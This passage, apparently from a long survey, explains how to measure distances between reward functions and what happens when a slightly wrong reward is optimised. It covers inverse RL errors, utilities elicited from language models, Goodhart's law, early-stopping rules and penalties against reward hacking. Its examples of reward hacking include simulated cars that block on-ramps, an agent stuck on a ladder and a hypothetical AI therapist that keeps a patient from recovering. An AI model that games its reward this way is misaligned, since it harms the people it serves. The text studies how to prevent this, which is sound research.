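The experiment left out the minimal canonicalisation because it took too much computation, so it did not directly test the projected angle. It also measured a different kind of regret from the one in the theorems. For each pair of rewards, the researchers found the best policy for each reward, measured that policy's normalised regret under the other reward, and averaged the two regrets. The results therefore indicate how well the distances predict the regret of fully trained agents, but not whether they track the regret for the worst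 pair of policies.

Nyanhongo and colleagues consider VAL's improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal. They also object that computing a value function can take about as much work as finding a good policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, and the user can choose one that is easy to evaluate. But each reward needs its own value function, which in a large environment is a learned estimate with its own errors.

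### The Reacher test

These errors were large when Skalse and colleagues tried VAL in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must move its fingertip to a target. The state has 11 continuous dimensions and the action has two, so they trained a neural network to estimate the value of a random policy and sampled transitions to estimate the distance. They did not halve the L2 distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

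| Reward compared with the original | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Original with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| Original plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the original | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but their sizes are far off. The shaped reward expresses the same preferences as the original, so the true distance between them is 0. Skalse and colleagues think noise inflated the estimates, because the calculation sums absolute differences, which makes every error positive.

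That cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated distance to the negative of the original was below the true value of 2. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would make them look less related than they are and pull every estimate towards 1.41, which fits both results. The estimates can still rank candidate rewards, but two rewards with an estimated distance of 0.9 could be equivalent.

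### Which policies, how many states and which environment

Some users don't need a guarantee that covers every pair of policies. An agent that perfectly optimises the altered reward in the kitchen loses nothing under the owner's reward, even though the two rewards are at a projected distance of 0.40. Skalse and Abate expect that rewards with the same best policies will often be far apart.

The two standards differ even when the rewards are close. In the ball, the best policy for R₂ has a normalised regret of D², while the worst pair of policies has a regret of nearly 2D. At D = 0.1, the regrets are 1% and about 20%. The second, stricter standard is appropriate if training may stop early or the best policy may become unavailable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

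The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, because norms on an infinite-dimensional space may differ by more than a constant factor. Reacher is continuous, so the proven guarantee would not apply there even if the estimate were perfect. In finite environments, these factors can grow with the number of dimensions.

All the guarantees hold only for one transition function and one discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved that for any two different transition functions, some pairs of rewards have a distance of 0 under the first and 1 under the second. In their example, two rewards both favour moving right on a slippery grid, but one favours moving left when the grid isn't slippery.

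The same can happen if only the discount factor changes. The distance between the owner's reward and the shaped version that seemed to favour dirt rises from 0 to 1 when γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Here too, a small change reverses the ranking only if the rewards are large. With the potential of 20 for a dirty floor, γ must fall below 0.8 to reverse the ranking, but with a potential of 2,000 it would only have to fall below 0.899.

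## Measuring the distance from an AI's values to human values

Every distance described so far compares two reward functions that someone has already written down. Both are given in the kitchen example, but nobody has a reward function for a real person, and usually nobody has one for an AI system either. Developers know which reward they trained a system on, but the trained system may in effect pursue something else.

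### What a comparison would need

Two reward functions can be compared only if they assign numbers to the same transitions. People care about things like friendship and fairness, while a language model reads and writes text, so someone has to choose a common description of the world, and that choice affects the measured distance. Suppose a robot can clean the floor with soap or bleach, and its owner has a baby who crawls on it. The robot's reward and the owner's can be identical if the states record only whether the floor is clean, but they may be far apart if the states also record what is on the floor. A more detailed description is safer, but it makes the reward harder to learn, and nobody can list everything a person might turn out to care about.

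The distance between a person's values and an AI's also depends on the environment, because STARC distances depend on the transition function and the discount factor. The environment that matters most is the one in which the AI will act, and the AI's actions may change it.

We also have to choose whose values to use. Averaging people's rewards requires a common scale, which can't be inferred from their choices between options. We could scale every person's reward vector to a length of 1. But if every two people in a large group are 0.61 apart, which is a cosine of 0.25, the average has a cosine of √0.25 = 0.5 with each of them. An AI that shared the group's average values exactly would still be at a distance of 0.5 from every member, and no other reward function has a higher average cosine with the group.

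Voting may not produce a reward function, because majority preferences can form a cycle that no set of utilities can reproduce. If one person ranks tea above coffee above water, another ranks coffee above water above tea, and a third ranks water above tea above coffee, a majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea.

### Whether there are reward functions to compare

Even one person may not have a reward function, because a reward function gives the same answer however a question is worded, and a person may not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. For three requests, it compares two wordings that it treats as equivalent, and it concludes that people form their ratings on the spot from whatever stands out in the text. For instance, "boron control systems" may sound more alarming than "boron levels".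 Three pairs is a small sample, though, and a different wording can suggest a different intention, which would make a different rating reasonable.

Language models can be very sensitive to wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, 20 times each. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other.

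There are two ways to fit behaviour that varies with wording into the theory. One is to make the wording part of the state. A reward function then exists, but one can infer little from it about situations with other wordings. The other is to average over many wordings and treat the variation as noise, but then the result depends on which wordings one includes.

Another idea is to have a language model write down the person's preferences as numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the numbers are consistent with each other. They asked six models questions about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person with stated preferences would pay for an item. The answers were so far from the best-fitting utility function that Ford and colleagues doubt any single utility function can summarise them.

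### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose that people do have reward functions and that researchers try to infer them from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Some features of the reward may stay undetermined even with unlimited data, and STARC distances measure how much this matters. In the kitchen example, a perfect expert who always sweeps might have any reward for which always sweeping is best. Two such rewards can be up to 121° apart, a distance of 0.87. A learner that picks one of them could therefore be further from the true reward than if it had picked an unrelated reward.

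Demonstrations with Boltzmann-distributed mistakes reduce this distance to 0 in the environment where the person acted, but only if the learner knows how the person makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about learning both a person's reward and her way of making mistakes from her behaviour. Even if the learner prefers simple explanations, degenerate solutions are always available. For example, someone who never sweeps may not mind dirt, or she may hate it and reliably choose the wrong action. These explanations predict the same behaviour from opposite rewards, so the learner needs some outside assumption about how competent people are.

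### When the model of human behaviour is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences will be somewhat inaccurate. Most methods assume that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk, while behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically and are often risk-averse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how wrong the inferred reward can be as a result.

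In this framework, a person with reward R follows the policy g(R), but the learner assumes that people follow f. It therefore returns some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is ε-robust to g if every such R′ is within ε of R. The definition also requires that the learned reward be within ε of the true one when f is correct, and that f can also produce every policy g produces. The results below use the distance D with the orthogonal projection.

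For Boltzmann rationality, Skalse and Abate found exactly which errors are tolerable. The model f is ε-robust to a person's actual behavior g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)), where t changes every reward function R by a distance of at most ε. The person must therefore behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different values. If the owner acts as though sweeping a dirty floor were worth 1.8 to her instead of 2, the learner infers 1.8, and the distance between the inferred reward function and her true one is only 0.03.

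The same holds for maximum causal entropy, a model in which people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The table shows how both models respond to particular errors, and includes the model of a perfect expert for comparison.

| Error | Guaranteed limit on the distance |
|---|---|
| Wrong β in Boltzmann rationality | 0 |
| Wrong weight on the bonus for randomness | 0 |
| Person acts on a reward within ε of her own | ε |
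| Person's policy differs slightly in an unknown way | None below 1 |
| Discount factor slightly wrong | None below 0.5 |
| Transition function slightly wrong | None below 0.5 |
| Any error, if the model assumes a perfect expert | No small limit |

The result for small unknown differences in the policy holds for every continuous model of behaviour, and is easiest to see when preferences are weak. If sweeping is worth 0.02 to the owner instead of 2, then with β = 1 she sweeps 50.5% of the time, while someone with the opposite reward sweeps 49.5%. An error of one percentage point in the observed policy is therefore enough to reverse the inferred values.

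Skalse and Abate show that ruling out small reward vectors does not solve this problem, because potential shaping can make both vectors arbitrarily long without changing either policy. Requiring the lengths of the canonical rewards to lie between two fixed positive limits would work better. In a finite environment, a small enough error in a Boltzmann-rational policy would then guarantee a small distance between the rewards. This restriction amounts to assuming that the person makes some mistakes but not too many.

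Shaping is harmless only with the discount factor γ used to construct it. Suppose a person can go straight to her goal or take a detour, and going straight is worth 0.5 more to her. The true γ is 0.9, but the learner assumes it is 0.91. The learner then cannot rule out a reward that also adds 91 for starting the detour and subtracts 100 for finishing it one step later, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. With the true γ, these changes add 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1 to the value of the detour, so the detour scores higher than going straight under the candidate reward. If the assumed γ were closer to the true value, larger changes would have the same effect.

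A wrong transition function has a similar effect through S′-redistribution, as in the earlier example of the worn brush.

The limit of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. When two almost opposite rewards fit the data equally well, any single answer is at least about 0.5 from one of them. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, which Skalse and Abate call nearly orthogonal, although orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart on their scale. It is still a large error. If the polytope of occupancy measures were a ball, the best policy for a reward at this distance would lose a quarter of the available return, and the worst-case regret would be 0.87.

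These theorems concern the reward functions that the data fail to rule out, but a sensible learner may never choose the bad ones. Someone who watches a person walk straight to her goal has no reason to suppose that detours involve payments of 91 and 100. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, but note that the restriction must not exclude the true one. They cite a 2021 experiment in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them. The evidence therefore supports improving the models, even though an imperfect model gives no guarantee without further assumptions.

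### Low training error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning a reward close to the true one on average over the training data does not ensure low regret, even if the model of human behaviour is right.

In the kitchen example, suppose the robot rests on a dirty floor in only 1% of the training data. The learned reward for this transition is 3 instead of 0, and the rewards for all other transitions are correct. The average error is then 0.03, or 1.5% of the range of the rewards. The best policy under the learned reward is never to sweep, which is the worst policy for the owner, so normalised regret is 1.

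The same construction works for any policy with a normalised regret of L whose transitions have a total probability of less than ε in the data. The learned reward gives each of these transitions the highest true reward found anywhere, and is correct for all other transitions. No single error exceeds the range of the rewards, so the average error is less than ε times that range. But the policy earns the maximum learned reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward despite its regret of L.

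A low enough average error does rule this out if the data include every possible transition. If each transition has a probability of at least p in the data and the average error is e, no single error exceeds e/p, and the regret is at most 2e / (p(1 − γ)). In a deterministic environment with 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the average error must be below about 0.004 for this bound to be lower than the largest possible regret, even if all transitions are equally likely in the data.

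A data set can't feasibly cover every bad policy well when there are many of them. If N bad policies have no transitions in common, the transitions of at least one make up no more than 1/N of the data. For example, a language model may have a million harmful answers it could give to one question. In any data set, at least one of these makes up at most a millionth of the answers, so a reward model could rate it highest and still have an average error of at most a millionth of the reward range.

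This proves that such a reward model can exist, but training may not produce one, because neural networks often generalise from answers they have seen to similar ones, and a harmful answer may resemble others in the data. The proof does mean that a low average error alone cannot provide the guarantee. In the kitchen example, the distance D is 0.83, which would reveal the mistake, but computing D requires the true reward for the rare transition, which the learner got wrong.

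### Agreement with a person's rankings

Researchers who have no true reward can still ask someone which of two behaviours is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used such judgments to build a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and the reward function ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The coefficient is

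σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only under the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. It also applies to gambles between trajectories.

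For example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which is more than staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and most people agree with the reward function about five and disagree about one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

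Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for a small grid game about finding food and water. Participants saw 12 trajectories in a ranking presented as an expert's. For some choices they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a given ranking. They chose the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the ranking came from the game's scoring rule, so the study did not test whether the coefficient captures what a person wants.

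Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgments supplied by one of the authors. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the rewards from the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

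The same paper turns the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns. In the limit as this function becomes a step, the best-scoring rewards are exactly those that order every labelled pair correctly. Random labelling errors do not change which rewards score best, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong. In three simulated tasks, rewards trained this way did as well as or better than those trained with the usual method.

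The coefficient has some of the invariances that a measure of distance should have. Positive scaling does not change it, and neither does potential shaping, as long as the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. S′-redistribution can change it when people compare single trajectories. With the 80% brush, the owner's reward is 2 for a failed attempt to sweep and 0 for an hour of rest, so the owner prefers the failed attempt. Under the equivalent reward of 10 for success and −30 for failure, the hour of rest is better. The coefficient therefore counts a disagreement between two rewards that rank all policies the same way.

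The larger weakness is that ranking a few trajectories leaves most of the reward unconstrained. A ranking of 12 trajectories constrains a reward in at most 11 dimensions. In a deterministic environment with 32 states and 4 actions, 96 dimensions affect the policy ordering, so at least 85 remain free. Reversing a typical true reward in those 85 dimensions and shrinking it in the other 11 can produce a reward that still gets a perfect coefficient of 1, even though its distance from the true reward is about 0.98.

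Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. But the 54 reward functions in that test had only four numbers each, which explains why so few trajectories were enough. With richer reward functions, a high coefficient shows agreement about the trajectories the person saw but does not limit regret elsewhere.

### Utilities elicited from language models

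Researchers can also question the AI. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented pairs in both orders and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

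P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. The fit improved with model size, and the largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other, as measured by the cosine between their lists of utilities. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

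The cosine between two lists of utilities comes closer than the other practical measures to a true distance. In a single choice among 500 outcomes, shaping can only add the same constant to every utility, and subtracting the average utility removes it. Once the lists are centred in this way, their cosine gives exactly the distance D for that choice.

The result still depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose that all utilities are 1 or −1, and that two agents agree about everyday matters and disagree completely about war. If 450 outcomes concern everyday matters and 50 concern war, D is 0.32. If those numbers are reversed, D is 0.95. A small D also does not rule out a serious error. If the worst of 500 outcomes is three standard deviations below the average, moving it to the top of the ranking produces a distance of 0.13.

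The human side of the comparison is weaker because a language model simulated the people. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' utilities for 150 US policies with those of more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. They also simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data. A small Llama model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of questions before they trained it to match and on 90.6% afterwards. These figures measure agreement with simulated preferences, and nobody in the study asked real people to rank the outcomes.

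A later paper, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), questions whether a single utility function describes language models well. In it, seven open-weight models compared every pair of items in sets of 50. Suppose every item has a fixed utility and the same kind of random noise. Then if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The models violated this condition more than chance would explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed.

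That test does not directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their model lets the noise differ between outcomes. If C's utility is very uncertain, A can beat C less often than A beats B. But no choice of variances can produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues report some cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one OpenAI model chose an athlete over an executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

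Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from a mixture of consistent rankings, with one ranking determining each answer. For the car dilemmas, they estimated an effective number of rankings between 1 and 4.9, depending on the model, and 2.6 for human data pooled from many people. If this is right, two systems can share some rankings even when their average answers are far apart, and a distance between averages would not show this overlap.

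However, the rankings do not necessarily represent different values. It took 4.9 rankings to explain one model's answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with one right answer. Some of the inconsistency must therefore come from ignorance or from shortcuts in how the models answer.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether elicited utilities affect what a model does. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so the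 judges could detect extra effort.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have worked equally well for any acceptable cause. They did, however, do worse work when the money would go to something harmful. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models picked their highest-utility answer to open-ended questions more than 60% of the time. Elicited utilities therefore seem to predict what a model will choose when asked to choose, but not how hard it will work. This is not enough for a regret bound, which assumes that the agent's whole policy follows from its reward function.

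### Comparing reward models

The reward models used to train language models are explicit functions, so researchers can compare them without eliciting anything. These comparisons show how well preference data determine a reward, though the reward models are not the values of the resulting language model.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, depending on the answer. Raw variance is a poor measure of disagreement because part of it may come from differences in scale or from a constant that a model adds to its scores for all answers to the same question. Neither affects which answers a model ranks higher, and preference data cannot determine the constant because it cancels in every comparison. Fully separate models might disagree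 more, since these ten shared the same underlying network and differed only in a small final layer.

Comparing rankings avoids the problem of constants and scale. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten public reward models rank one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. With one-word answers, it is possible to score a model's entire vocabulary. But agreement on single words would be weak evidence of agreement on the longer answers that reward models are meant to score.

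A better comparison would subtract each model's average score for a question and then compute D over a broad set of answers. This could establish a minimum error without requiring a human reward. If two reward models are 0.6 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the human reward, whatever that reward is. A small distance would show much less, since models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

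## What happens when a slightly wrong reward is optimised

The loss from optimising a wrong reward depends both on its distance from the true reward and on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes behaviour towards the reward's maximum. For example, exam results usually reflect what students know, but a student under enough pressure may find it easier to cheat than to learn. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

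### How the true return rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law with the polytope of occupancy measures. They expect most training to roughly follow steepest ascent, always changing behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior of the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy reward, so the true return also rises if the angle between the projected proxy and true rewards is below 90°.

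The path then reaches a wall of the polytope, where some frequency has fallen to zero, and slides along that wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy return. In two dimensions the wall is a straight line, and the slide also raises the true return if the arrows for the two rewards lean to the same side of the line's perpendicular. If they lean to opposite sides, the slide lowers the true return.

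The kitchen's polytope is a triangle, so we can follow the whole path that training takes. Suppose the manufacturer improves the dust sensor, so that sweeping a clean floor earns 0.4 instead of 0, while sweeping a dirty floor still earns 1. This reduces the projected angle between the proxy and the owner's reward from 86° to 43°. Training starts from a robot that chooses its action by coin toss each hour.

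| Stage | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Start: sweep half the time | 3.65 | 10 |
| Wall: sweep every dirty floor and 46% of clean ones | 5.06 | 13.5 |
| End: sweep only dirty floors | 5.26 | 10.5 |

At the wall, the proxy arrow is 8° to one side of the perpendicular and the owner's arrow is 35° to the other. Gaining the last 4% of the proxy return therefore lowers the true return by 3, out of a possible 20. If sweeping a clean floor earned 0.5, the angle between the two rewards would be 33° and both arrows would lean to the same side. The path would then slide the other way along the wall, to the policy of always sweeping, and the true return would rise to 20.

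The true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular, so a close proxy is safer. In more dimensions, the path can hit many walls. Karwowski and colleagues proved that steepest ascent gains proxy return more and more slowly, which means the proxy arrow gets closer to the perpendicular at each new wall. A smaller error is then enough to turn the path against the true reward, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

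### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grids of up to 14 × 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing either the size of a bonus for acting randomly or how reliably a Boltzmann-rational agent picks the best action.

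Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a fall in true return after an initial rise. This percentage includes very small falls, which were much more common than large ones. It also depends on how the researchers chose the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. In a separate test on random environments, proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls (correlation 0.29) and earlier peaks. The number of states had no significant effect on the size of the fall.

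Optimising a proxy can miss much of the possible true return even when the true return barely falls from its peak. With the original dust sensor, the true return rises from 10 to 10.55 and then falls by only 0.02, but the robot still misses nearly half the possible return. The experiment measured only the fall from the peak, so the other 80.7% of cases may include proxies that were poor from the start.

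### Stopping early

Training could stop before the true return falls, but nobody can observe the true return directly. Karwowski and colleagues found a rule that needs only an upper bound θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let P be the projected proxy reward and J_P the proxy return. Training stops at policy πᵢ if the next step would satisfy

[J_P(πᵢ₊₁) − J_P(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖P‖

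The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in the occupancy measure. In the interior of the polytope it equals ‖P‖, the highest possible value, because the path moves straight along the proxy arrow. It drops at a wall. If it drops below sin θ times ‖P‖, the step is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy arrow. Some reward within θ of the proxy is more than 90° away from the step, so the step would lower the return under that reward. If the left side is at least sin θ times ‖P‖, the step does not lower the return under any reward within θ of the proxy.

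The rule therefore guarantees that the true return never falls, provided θ really is an upper bound. With steepest ascent, the policy it stops at also has the highest worst-case return of any policy along the path, where the worst case is taken over true rewards of a fixed size.

In the kitchen, with the sensor that gives 0.4 for a clean floor and θ = 43°, the rule stops training at the wall, and the owner gets a true return of 13.5 instead of 10.5. With the sensor that gives 0.5 and θ = 33°, the rule also stops at the wall, with a true return of 14. Further training would have raised this to 20, so the owner loses 30% of the possible range. The rule stops there because it has to account for every reward within θ of the proxy, and further training would lower the return under some of them.

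In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up a lot of true return. The average loss was about 10% in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. Some runs gained from stopping, and in random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%.

Finding θ is harder. The rule may give no protection if the assumed bound is too small, while too large a bound stops training sooner than necessary, and at 90° training may never start. Skalse and Abate's results on inverse reinforcement learning show that small mistakes about a person's discount factor or environment can make it impossible to guarantee a bound below about 60°. With θ = 60°, training must stop as soon as the rate of gain falls below 87% of its maximum.

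One can also gather more information about the true reward when the rule would stop training. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that refines the proxy at each such point, then continues training with the new proxy and a smaller θ. They proved that the procedure ends at an optimal policy for the true reward if the refinements can make θ as small as necessary.

### A small reward in the wrong place

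Optimisation can turn a small error in the reward into the worst possible outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this in an environment with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
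- The terminal goal has a reward of M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The two parameters are M, the size of the prize, and ε, which determines how often the agent can reach it. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their long-run average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves on and averages 0.97. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal, stays there and averages −1.

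Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives M/20, or 5, for the instrumental goal. Under the proxy, always moving on averages only 1.03 per step, because the agent spends 98% of its time trying to leave the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there, one step from the prize, and never collects it, so its normalised regret is 1. With this proxy, the same thing happens whenever ε is below 1/19.

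The general mistake is to confuse a state's reward with its value, which includes the rewards the state leads to. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing a fixed share of the value into the reward, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example, a share of just over 2% is enough. Potential shaping with the same values would do no harm, because without discounting the agent would earn no bonus for staying in the same state.

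This mistake can occur in reward learning when people compare fragments of behaviour. A person may prefer a fragment because of where it leads, while the usual method assumes that she judges it only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues showed that if the fragments are single transitions from the same state, the method can learn the value function instead of the reward. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

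Their theorem covers only the three-state environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often and can stay indefinitely in states that are valuable only because of what they lead to. For example, an AI therapist might keep a patient repeating the same small step towards recovery, since a cured patient would stop coming.

Whether the error counts as small depends on the distance used. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the proxy that gives 5 for the instrumental goal is about 0.03. The distance D with the orthogonal projection is about 0.94 when there is hardly any discounting. The prize has the most weight in EPIC, but the projection gives it less because the agent can rarely reach it. A STARC distance would therefore have detected the problem with this proxy, though the earlier example with the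 rare emergency shows that it does not always do so.

### Penalising departure from a reference policy

A bound on θ must hold for the whole reward function, including parts that matter only for behaviour nobody has seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy be good on familiar behaviour. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and call a proxy r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that this policy visits. They define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

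In one simulation, a few self-driving cars influenced the traffic on a highway. The true goal was short journeys, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. In the kitchen example, if the reference robot sweeps 90% of the time, its true return is 18. On this robot's behaviour, the proxy that gives 0.4 for a clean floor has a correlation of 0.57 with the owner's reward. Optimising the proxy reduces the true return to 10.5, which is reward hacking. If the reference robot tosses a coin instead, its true return is 10. The same final policy is then not reward hacking, because 10.5 is above 10, even though the true return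 peaked at 13.5 during optimisation.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true gain over the reference policy:

(true gain)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Gains are changes in average discounted reward per step, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. Each state-action pair has a ratio, the new policy's frequency divided by the reference policy's, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

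The bound can be derived by measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². A new policy can shift any quantity's average by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation. The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from a gain in the true reward.

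This suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty of σ_P√(1 − r²) · √χ². A policy that scores higher than the reference policy on this objective is certain to improve the true return. Sometimes no policy does. For the kitchen robot that sweeps 90% of the time, the penalty exceeds the proxy gain for every possible change, so the method would leave the robot as it is. This prevents the fall to 10.5 but also the improvement from 18 to 20.

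The bound assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference policy has no chance of doing, since the ratio of frequencies would otherwise be infinite. It also requires a value for r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, also treats the true reward as hidden but assumes that the correlation holds. One could estimate r by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which is easier than bounding θ for every possible policy. But r does not measure shared preferences, because potential shaping can change it without changing the ranking of policies.

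Developers already use a related penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's. The χ² divergence penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in five settings. The table shows true returns, where higher is better. The results with penalties use the best penalty strength for each method.

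| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every setting. In the insulin task, penalising unusual actions did not help, because each slightly low dose looks normal, but together they eventually push the patient's glucose far out of the healthy range. Penalising unusual states catches this. A language model that gives a single answer has no later states, so the two kinds of penalty differ only in the divergence they use.

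The comparison somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because choosing the best strength required the true reward. In the language model test, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model.

### Quantilisation

Another approach is to limit how much more likely any action becomes, rather than penalise unusual behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper presented in 2016, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantiliser starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

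No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the proxy leaves out some cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times as high. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee as follows, where k is the expected hidden cost under the base distribution:

expected true value ≥ expected proxy value − k/q

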